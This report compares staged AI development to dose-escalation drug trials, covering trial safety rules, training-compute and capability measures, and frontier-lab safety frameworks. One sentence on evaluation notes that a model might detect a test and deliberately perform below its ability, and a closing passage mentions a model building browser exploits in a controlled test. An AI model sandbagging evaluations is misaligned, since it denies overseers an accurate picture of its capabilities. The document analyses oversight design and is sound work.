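# Dose, cohort, observation window and stopping rule: reading staged AI scaling as a dose-escalation trial

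## How early drug trials raise the dose step by step

A dose-escalation trial is the standard way to learn how much of a new drug people can tolerate. Researchers give a low dose to a few people, wait, and give a higher dose to the next few only if any side effects so far have been acceptable. Companies that build artificial intelligence face a similar problem, because each new system can do more than the last, more people use it, and nobody knows beforehand which step will cause serious harm. Some people who work on AI have looked to drug testing for guidance. How far the comparison holds depends on details of the clinical procedure that outsiders rarely see, so this report describes the procedure first.

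### The starting dose

Drug trials in people usually run in phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in a small group, phases 2 and 3 test whether the drug works in larger groups of patients, and phase 4 monitors it after approval. Phase 1 begins with the first-in-human trial, whose participants are often healthy volunteers who get no medical benefit from the drug.

Choosing the first dose means extrapolating from tests on animals and on cells in a dish. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) gives two main starting points. One is the "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which test animals show no visible harm. The other is the "minimal anticipated biological effect level", the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans. The sponsor, the company responsible for the trial, starts from one of these and normally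 divides it by a safety factor. Choosing that factor calls for more caution when the drug is novel, when its effects last or cannot be undone, or when animals are a poor guide to how people will respond.

The protocol, the written plan for the trial, must also include the largest permitted increase between doses, a ceiling, and a maximum number of cohorts. A cohort is the group that receives one dose level before anyone considers the next. The agency cares more about exposure, the amount of drug that reaches the body, than about dose, because the same dose can produce different exposures in different people. Reviewers checking whether a trial has reached its ceiling should look at the most exposed individual, not the cohort's average.

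### TGN1412 and the case for going one at a time

On 13 March 2006, in a private trials unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London, staff gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men and salt water to two others. The drug stimulates immune cells called T cells, and no human had received it before. The dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight looked tiny, since it was 1/500 of the dose that monkeys had tolerated (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

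The infusions began at 8 a.m. and were given ten minutes apart, and the sixth man to get the drug received it at 9, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006), by Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who later treated the men, puts the onset of severe headache at 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. So all six had received the drug by about the time the first man could have warned anyone. Attarwala writes that he was already ill when staff infused the last volunteer, which the timings only just allow. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, for 8 and 16 days, but all six survived.

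The working party found that neither the medicines regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee had questioned the interval between volunteers. Yet a written opinion on the sponsor's notepaper had named the reaction that occurred, a sudden release of inflammatory signalling molecules, as a low risk that nobody could exclude. The information sheet mentioned that dosing would be staggered "for practical reasons".

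A longer gap would have put fewer men in intensive care, but it would not have made the dose safe. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* cites later analyses that estimated the drug had occupied about 90% of its target receptors, whereas designers of such antibodies usually aim for well under 10%. The trial lacked both a cautious starting dose, which limits how severe the first unexpected reaction is, and adequate staggering, which limits how many people have that reaction.

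CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported that a British expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose in trials of this type to one person, then waiting long enough for reactions to appear before dosing anyone else. The European agency issued its first guideline in 2007 and revised it in 2017, after a healthy volunteer died in a French trial of the compound BIA 10-2474. *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018* summarises a talk in which David Jones, a British regulator, described these events.

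### Waiting, reviewing and stopping

The European Medicines Agency's revised guideline makes sentinel dosing the default in every cohort, including the later ones. One person, the sentinel, receives the active drug before the rest of the cohort. If the trial uses a placebo, a second person can receive that at the same time. A sponsor who wants to skip sentinel dosing has to give a scientific reason.

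After the sentinel is dosed, staff count harms for a fixed time, called the observation window, before deciding whether to go on. The guideline sets no universal length for this window, which depends on how long the drug stays in the body, how long it acts, and how uncertain the sponsor is about it. A second wait separates one cohort from the next, and the review then covers all earlier cohorts as well as the latest. This is meant to catch late harms. If the protocol requires 48 hours of safety data and someone falls ill on day seven, the event still counts at the next decision. Investigators may extend a review if the protocol provides for it, but the sponsor must file a formal amendment to shorten one.

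Some harms appear only after an observation window of this kind has closed. Attarwala also describes the case of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug. A pilot study treated 43 patients for two or four weeks and found no sign of liver damage on first examination. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient's liver began to fail, and the investigators stopped treatment for everyone. Seven more patients became severely ill after that, and five of them died.

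A review group must decide on each dose increase and put its conclusions in writing before the trial proceeds. The protocol names the group's members and lists their powers and their ties to the sponsor. The agency asks sponsors to consider including independent experts but does not require them. The protocol also limits the group's discretion through stopping rules, which are conditions fixed in advance under which dosing halts at once. In trials with healthy volunteers, these rules must at a minimum halt dosing after one serious reaction in one person, if the drug is even a possible cause, or after two severe but non-serious reactions in the same cohort. Once a cohort has triggered a rule against escalation, nobody may repeat that dose level.

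### Trials that go looking for toxicity

Cancer trials, by contrast, traditionally enrol people with late-stage disease for whom other treatments have failed, and many cancer drugs do harm at the doses at which they help. Investigators therefore count dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) instead of aiming for zero serious reactions. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) defines a DLT as a serious adverse event that impairs a patient's usual activities and requires treatment. Investigators typically count only DLTs that occur in the first cycle of treatment.

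Investigators then look for the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), the highest dose whose estimated DLT rate is at or below a chosen target. Statisticians often define the MTD more precisely as the dose at which the probability of a DLT equals the target, as *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* does. With a target of 25%, a successful trial selects a dose that seriously harms about one patient in four.

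The European Medicines Agency considers the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) approach inappropriate for healthy volunteers. "Dose escalation" therefore refers to two different procedures. One stops the trial after a single serious reaction, while the other keeps raising the dose until serious reactions reach a rate that patients with few other options might accept. Anyone who applies dose escalation to another field has to specify which procedure they mean.

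The second bargain also rests on the assumption that more drug means more benefit. This suits chemotherapy, where benefit and toxicity rise together. But *Key Considerations for Improving Dosage Optimization in Oncology*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), explains that many newer cancer drugs reach their full effect well before their maximum tolerated dose. By one count, nearly half the patients in late-stage trials of one class of these drugs needed their dose reduced. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Optimus to move the field away from simply choosing the highest tolerable dose.

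### The 3+3 rule

Most first-in-human cancer trials still decide when to escalate by a rule simple enough to fit on a card. Jaki and colleagues trace it to a course held in Brussels in 1972 and cite a survey that found it in 96.7% of phase 1 trials published in 2007 and 2008. It runs as follows:

- Treat three patients at the current dose. If none has a DLT, go up to the next dose.
- If exactly one has a DLT, treat three more at the same dose. Go up only if none of those three has one.
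- In every other case, stop escalating or step down.

Since the rule is mechanical, its behaviour is easy to calculate. Li (2026), in *The Statistical Compass*, sets out the derivation. Let p be the true probability of a DLT at the current dose, and suppose that patients react independently. Three patients all escape a DLT with probability (1 − p)³. Exactly one of three has a DLT with probability 3p(1 − p)², and the next three must then all escape, which brings in another factor of (1 − p)³. These are the only two routes upward, so

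chance of escalating = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³

| True DLT rate at this dose | No DLT in the first three | One DLT, then none in the next three | Chance of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.9% | 17.7% | 90.6% |
| 20% | 51.2% | 19.7% | 70.9% |
| 30% | 34.3% | 15.1% | 49.4% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The rule is most reliable when a dose is either very safe or very toxic. *A phase I study of pazopanib in combination with escalating doses*, a thyroid cancer trial that used the rule, gives a better than 95% chance of escalating when the true rate of serious harm is 5%, and less than 5% when it is 70%. The rule is less reliable between those rates. It escalates past a dose that seriously harms 30% of patients about half the time, and past one that harms 50% about one time in six. If four successive doses have true rates of 10, 20, 30 and 50%, the trial has a 32% chance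 of escalating past the first three and treating people at the fourth.

Small cohorts give imprecise estimates of how often a dose causes dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). Jaki and colleagues calculate that when one patient in three has a DLT, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. With two in six, it still runs from 4.3% to 77.7%. Even if none of three patients has a DLT, that rules out only true rates above about 63% at the usual 95% level. Six patients have only a 0.6% chance of revealing a rare reaction that affects one person in a thousand.

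Li's complaint is that the 3+3 rule has no stated target rate of toxicity. One extra toxicity among six patients also reverses the decision. Newer designs improve on this by stating a target, and many fit a curve to the results from every dose. The 3+3 rule remains tolerable mostly because the doses start low, the steps are limited, a doctor watches each patient, and the harm is confined to the person who took the drug.

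### Where AI comes in

AI developers also proceed in stages, though nobody designed the stages as a trial. The first stage is a training run, a long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit a very large body of data. The company then tests the model and may have its own staff use it, which is called internal deployment, before releasing it to selected customers or to everyone. Several developers have also published safety frameworks, which are policies on catastrophic risk that call for stronger safeguards when a model has dangerous abilities.

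*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for this whole sequence: assess the risks before deployment, use the assessment to decide how to deploy, and keep monitoring afterwards. It also suggested that developers of the most advanced models avoid large jumps in capability from one generation to the next. A trial protocol similarly caps the increase between doses, but it sets the cap as a number.

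Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares AI to drugs in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that the best analogy for AI at its present stage is to cars, airplanes or drugs, technologies that a modern economy needs and that can kill large numbers of people if badly designed. He wants to model AI regulation on aviation regulation. Models above a threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas of risk, and the government could block or reverse a release. Later in the essay he calls for faster drug regulation, because he expects AI to produce more new medicines than the present system can handle. His proposal for AI borrows the idea of a check before release from these industries, but it doesn't include small cohorts or rising doses.

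*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an undated essay by a physician with experience of clinical trials, matches the steps of drug development with those of AI development. It finds a fair resemblance up to the end of laboratory testing, but no AI equivalent of the controlled trials in people that follow. The essay draws lessons about independent checks, testing a product separately for each use, and spending. It puts safety and quality at 50 to 90% of drug development costs, compared with low single digits for AI. The AI figure is rough and relies on unnamed insiders.

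The essay's most concrete proposal is statistical and starts from the weakness that the 3+3 arithmetic exposes. If n independent attempts produce no bad event, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand well-funded teams could extract a dangerous ability from a model would thus take about 3,000 attempts, which would cost $3 billion at a million dollars each. The physician also concedes that drug trials test whether a product hurts the person who takes it and have no procedure for a customer who uses it against other people, a limit that no sample size removes.

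Neither writer says what the dose would be. A developer can separately raise the computing power behind a model, its measured abilities, the actions it may take unsupervised, or the number of people who can use it. Unlike a trial, which has a list of participants who gave consent, an AI system can harm people who never used it. It is also unclear how long to wait between steps, since pharmacologists can measure how fast a drug leaves the body, but a model has no obvious equivalent of that rate. Someone would have to define in advance the harm that blocks the next step, and decide whether one case is enough or only a certain rate of cases. Someone other than the people who want to take the next step would also need the power to stop it, and even the European guideline only asks sponsors to consider such an arrangement.

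## Training compute as the dose

Nobody in a drug trial has to argue about what the dose is. A pharmacist measures out a number of milligrams, and the protocol lists the next amount before the first volunteer arrives. With AI the choice is open. Milligrams have properties that make a stepwise trial possible, and any AI quantity proposed as the dose needs them too. They amount to five tests:

- Experimenters can set the quantity in advance. They choose the amount before exposure begins instead of discovering it afterwards.
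- They can measure it, and two people who measure the same dose get the same figure.
- They can raise it in small steps, so that the first step too far does limited damage.
- Risk rises with it. Otherwise good results at a low dose give no guidance about when to worry at a higher one.
- They can reduce it. When a dose proves too high, the next patient gets less, and the drug already given wears off.

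The same five tests apply to every candidate. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a natural place to start because legislators have already written it into law.

### From operations to effective compute

A language model consists of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

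training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula holds for a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only that fraction counts in the formula.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) puts the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on that much text would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and training one with a trillion parameters would take 9 × 10²⁵. A developer chooses the parameter count and the amount of text before the run begins, so raw compute is about as easy to set in advance and to measure as a drug dose in milligrams.

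Raw compute is an imperfect measure of the dose because researchers keep finding better training methods, so the same number of operations produces more ability each year. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer uses 3 times as much compute and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute rises ninefold. If both gains took a year, then at that rate raw compute would quadruple in about 15 months and effective compute in half that time.

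With this correction, developers can't calculate effective compute from a training plan, because they learn how much a new method helps only by training a model with it and testing the result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as a performance gain equal to the gain from multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during training by measuring performance on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. Raw compute is like a drug's dose because the developer sets it, while effective compute is closer to exposure, the amount of the drug that the body absorbs. Effective compute probably tracks danger better than raw compute does.

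### A test at every fourfold rise

Anthropic once used effective compute to set the steps of a real escalation procedure. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also set a calendar-based trigger for testing.

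Anthropic paired the fourfold interval between tests with a sixfold safety buffer. It meant to design the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold rise in effective compute away from becoming dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units. The tests should then start to give warnings at 10 units. A model that passes at 9.9 units can grow to just under 40 before the next test, which gives a warning while the model is still a 1.5-fold rise away from danger. The company would then pause training unless the stronger safeguards were ready. The scheme works as long as the interval between tests is smaller than the buffer.

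Anthropic's rule limited how much a model's training compute could grow between tests, much as a trial protocol limits how much the dose can increase at each step. Unlike the protocol, the rule did not limit the total size of a training run, so a developer could plan a run a hundred times larger than the last one and test along the way. Anthropic acknowledged that tests on a partly trained model might underestimate its abilities, because the later stages of training that bring them out had not yet happened.

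Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer first, in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer it needed. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also lists an admission from the same month that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, and judged the risk minimal. A fourfold interval was safe only because it was smaller than a known buffer, so once the buffer was unknown, the choice of four was convenient but unjustified.

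The fourfold trigger stayed in place until 2026. Under the 2025 version of the policy, a model counted as "notably more capable" and needed a full assessment if its effective compute had risen fourfold or if it had accumulated six months of improvements from fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the official in charge of the policy asked for it.

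Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has no fourfold trigger. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. A similar rule covers models used internally that pose significantly greater risks. The policy gives no multiple for "significantly", so the company's staff decide, after the model exists, what counts as a step.

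### How large is a fourfold step?

Many cancer trials have used modified Fibonacci dosing, which raises the dose by 100%, then by 67%, 50% and 40%, and then by about 33% each time. The steps shrink because early doses are usually far below the toxic range, while later ones may be within it. A fourfold step in training compute is a 300% increase, three times the largest step in that sequence.

The table below compares ways of climbing from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations. Its last column uses a power law explained below.

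| Size of each step | Rise | Steps from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Fall in loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third more | 33% | 17 | 1.4% |
| Doubling | 100% | 7 | 3.4% |
| Fourfold | 300% | 4 | 6.7% |

A developer who followed the modified Fibonacci sequence from its beginning would need 14 steps. The fourfold rule has far fewer steps, so it gives the developer far fewer chances to look at the results and stop. It also allows a larger overshoot. If serious danger begins just above the last tested level, the next test may come only when training compute is almost four times the level where the danger began. In the late stages of a cancer trial, the next dose would exceed the dangerous level by only a third.

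Defenders of large steps can reply that ability grows far more slowly than compute. Researchers measure a language model's prediction error by its loss, and lower is better. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05 when the developer divides the compute well between parameters and data:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Measured by loss, a fourfold increase in compute is then a small step. It multiplies the loss by 4^(−0.05), or 0.933, which is a fall of 6.7%. The hundredfold increase in the table lowers the loss by only about 21%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

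But loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Caputo notes that loss tracks practical ability reasonably well across many tasks, but that models occasionally show abilities nobody predicted from their training. A 6.7% fall in loss could leave a model's knowledge of pathogens almost unchanged or improve it enough for a novice to use. Percentage increases in drug dose have the same limitation, since a 33% rise can be trivial for one compound and lethal for another. Trials deal with this by estimating how the rate of toxicity rises with dose. Nobody has a comparable curve relating effective compute to the probability of serious harm, so comparing step sizes can show that AI developers run fewer checks than drug trials do, but not whether they run too few.

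Loss falls slowly as compute grows, which makes large steps look gentle but also makes effective compute hard to measure. Estimating compute from loss means raising the ratio of losses to the power 1/0.05, or 20, so a 1% error in the loss becomes a 22% error in effective compute, and a 3% error becomes 81%. Fourfold steps are just about large enough to distinguish from errors of that size, but increases of a third often would not be. Effective compute may therefore be too imprecise a scale for the fine steps of a late-stage cancer trial.

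Anthropic's 2025 policy also allowed for shrinking steps, though the resemblance to Fibonacci dose escalation is probably coincidental. If a model was found to be just below a capability threshold, the responsible official could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. The policy gave no figure for the smaller step.

### Compute thresholds in law

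Legislators use raw compute to decide which models and companies the rules cover. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its abilities, but Caputo expects the compute figure to matter more in practice because it gives regulators a specific cutoff.

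A US executive order set a higher threshold, 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since adopted the same figure. The dense trillion-parameter model described above would therefore fall under the European rule but just below the threshold in the two state laws.

The rules that Anthropic proposed to the US government in June 2026, alongside Amodei's essay, would use the lower European threshold. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age*, they would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it wants the government to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace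 compute with measures of capability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills under consideration in December that would have a new regulator set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

A compute threshold of this kind works more like the rule that decides which products need a trial than like a dose level. The European, Californian and New York laws set no limit on the size of the next step, so a company already above the threshold may go from 10²⁶ operations in one training run to 10²⁸ in the next. A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a developer could stay just under 10²⁵ operations for three years while its effective compute rose 27-fold, which is more than two of Anthropic's old fourfold steps.

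### What the count leaves out

The power law above describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add ability in several other ways. One is reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. A regulator can at least count the computing operations this uses, and the Californian law includes them in its total, but a curve fitted to pretraining can't predict how much ability they will add.

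The training total does not include the compute a model uses to reason at run time. A model often does better when it works through a problem at length than when it answers at once. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the model with 100 billion parameters makes a thousand attempts at a problem and writes 10,000 tokens each time, it uses 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the compute used to train it. Caputo argues that the European rule, which refers to the cumulative compute used for training, would have to be read generously to cover run-time reasoning.

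He wrote in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs. He thought pretraining might be reaching its limit, though he noted that others disagreed. His point about reasoning does not depend on who was right, because a legal count of training operations leaves out reasoning in either case.

Distillation also breaks the link between a model's training compute and its ability. A developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, and the small model gains some of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The small model's own training total may be modest, but it depends on the large model's enormous training run. Scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a plan of work, can add ability without further training.

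Anthropic accounted for some of this from the start. Its 2023 policy classed a model as dangerous if it already had certain abilities or could acquire them through further techniques costing less than 1% of its training cost. So adding under 1% to the cost might make a model dangerous by this definition, while routine tests were due only after a 300% rise in effective compute. The company dealt with this mismatch by applying such techniques during testing, which is sensible, but it means that the safety of each step depended on the tests and very little on the size of the step.

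Models trained with equal compute can also pose unequal risks. Two runs of 9 × 10²⁴ operations might divide the total differently between parameters and data, and a lopsided division wastes much of it. One developer might remove papers on dangerous viruses from the training text while another adds more, and only the second model might be able to help someone make a weapon. A drug's purity and formulation matter too, but researchers hold those fixed as they raise the dose in a trial. AI developers usually change the data, methods and compute together.

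Developers can only partly reduce the dose. They can make the next model smaller, or withdraw a model and go back to its predecessor. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for such a withdrawal if the company could not protect a model adequately, and for deleting the model's parameters if it could not secure them against theft. Neither measure affects copies that someone has already stolen or that the developer has published. Improved methods also remain known, so returning to last year's compute does not restore the level of ability it produced then.

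Some of these gaps close if regulators count all of a company's compute instead of one training run. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that companies spend at least, for example, 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including reinforcement learning, experiments and the company's own use of AI for research. Regulators would adjust the shares as they measured how fast capabilities were rising. This version of the dose is much easier to reduce, because a regulator can cut the 5% share without undoing a finished run. It still misses gains from better methods. According to the proposal, even if customers received all the compute, people would keep finding more efficient ways to run models, and companies might stockpile training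 data beforehand.

### The case for keeping compute

Training compute is the only candidate for the dose that a developer knows before training starts. The others require a model that already exists, since nobody can measure the abilities of an untrained model, give it permissions or release it to a first group of users. Some of the danger arrives as soon as training ends, because thieves can steal a model that no customer has used. A rule that should apply before then can use little besides compute.

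Caputo has doubts about using training compute, but he describes its practical advantages. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so governments can see who is preparing one. Rules based on compute apply to a few rich companies that can bear the cost. Past runs can also be used to forecast roughly what the next will produce. The forecast is most reliable when one developer scales up a familiar method by a modest amount, which is also when small steps are possible.

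Developers could therefore use compute to limit the size of each increase, even though it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a developer promised that no model would exceed four times the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested. If the developer expected its methods to be three times as efficient by the next model, it could raise raw compute by only a third, the same increase as in the later steps of modified Fibonacci dosing. If the methods turned out to be five times as efficient, effective compute would rise nearly sevenfold, and only a test during the training run would reveal it.

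## Measured capability as the dose

If only a test can show how far a model has advanced, the test result might serve as the dose. Each step would then be an increase in what the model can do, regardless of how much the developer spends on compute. Safety frameworks already tend towards this approach, since their safeguards depend on a model's dangerous abilities, whatever it took to build.

Pharmacologists would compare measured capability to exposure rather than to the administered dose. To measure exposure, staff draw blood at intervals and a laboratory measures the drug's concentration. Researchers summarise the resulting curve by its peak and the area under it, which reflects the body's total exposure over time. The curves differ between people because some absorb more of a drug or break it down more slowly. Exposure usually predicts harm better than dose does, but researchers in a first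 trial can only choose a dose and then measure the concentration it produces.

Compute and capability are related in much the same way. A developer administers compute, along with data and training methods, and then has to measure what the finished model can do.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI capability is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The agent usually works several times faster than the human.

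METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If h is the horizon, t the time a human needs and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

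odds of success = (h / t)^β

When t equals h, the odds of success are even. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 (80%) on a 3-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 48-hour task.

A 50% success rate is convenient for measurement, but an attacker who can retry may accept a much lower one. Ten independent attempts at that 48-hour task would produce at least one success 89% of the time. In practice, retrying helps less than this. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

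Horizons have since grown quickly. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the figures for two Claude models in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The latest figure comes from a news report, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which also puts the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

| Model | 50% time horizon | METR's estimate dates from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 |
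| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | February 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about one work week | November 2026 |

The longer horizons are much less certain than the short ones. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase over its predecessor's horizon of about 5 hours could be almost nothing or thirteenfold. METR (2026) had already noted in January that its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks the newest models could not do, and by May it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added longer tasks, but the title of its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), still describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

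### Composite indices

A time horizon covers one family of tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one scale. Indices of this type usually rely on item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness s. A fitting program then looks for the values that best reproduce all the observed scores:

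expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Adding ten to every C and every D would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. A model that scores 174 is therefore not 5% more capable than one that scores 166, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with scores of 169, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

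### Thresholds that name a danger

Safety frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which describe a dangerous ability in words and leave the developer to decide whether a model has it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels in each of three areas. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to such harm.

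| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people |
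| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, or makes it about five times as fast for months |

High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development too. Staff run tests that stand in for the danger, such as questions about laboratory procedure or simulated break-ins. People inside the company then judge what the results mean, without a formula.

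### How capability does as a dose

Capability's main advantage over compute is that it is more closely related to harm. It reflects gains from better algorithms, distillation and reasoning at run time, which a count of training operations misses or understates. But capability fails the first test for a dose, because a developer can't set it in advance and staff can measure it only after the step has happened.

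Two people who measure the same model's capability may get different figures. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that what a model can do depends on context, prompting and connected tools. METR therefore begins each evaluation by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks and choosing a suitable scaffold. A less careful tester would get a lower reading from the same model, as would anyone whose model detected the test and performed below its ability.

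Estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks add further error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that shift equals more than four months of progress. Time horizons are therefore a better guide to how fast models are improving than to whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

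A model's score on Epoch's index can change even when the model does not. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, while the October newsletter gives them 169 and 166. Presumably new test results changed the fit.

Small steps are hard to guarantee too. The central estimate of the time horizon more than doubled in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whereas under the trend up to 2025 it should have grown by at most a third. Mantell and Stewart describe a sharper jump on the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, where within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Six months is also the longest gap Anthropic allows between regular risk reports.

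It isn't even clear what a small step would be. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no interval scale, on which an extra point would always stand for the same amount of improvement. Fithian (2026) found, for example, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI systems hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule that capped growth in time horizon at a fixed multiple would therefore be stricter in some parts of the scale than in others.

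This is less damaging than it looks, because the 3+3 rule uses only the order of the doses, not the distance between them. Capability scores could support a similar procedure if they ranked models by danger, which they probably do, roughly, within a single domain.

Models can rank differently in different domains. Astra scores two points higher than Fable 5.1 overall in Lee's analysis but three points lower on software engineering. Suppose two models both score 166 on the general index, but one scores 160 on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index and the other 171. These cybersecurity scores are real ones from October 2026, when GLM-5.3, the best model whose parameters anyone could download, scored 160 and Opus 5.5 and Astra each scored 171. Mantell and Stewart put GLM-5.3 about six to seven months behind the leading closed models, and warn that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only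 a few tests. A rule based on the general index would treat the two hypothetical models as the same dose, even though one would be about half a year ahead of the other in cybersecurity.

The weaker model, GLM-5.3, would not be harmless either. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. The index can rank GLM-5.3 below Astra, but it can't show the score at which attacks on ordinary software become cheap.

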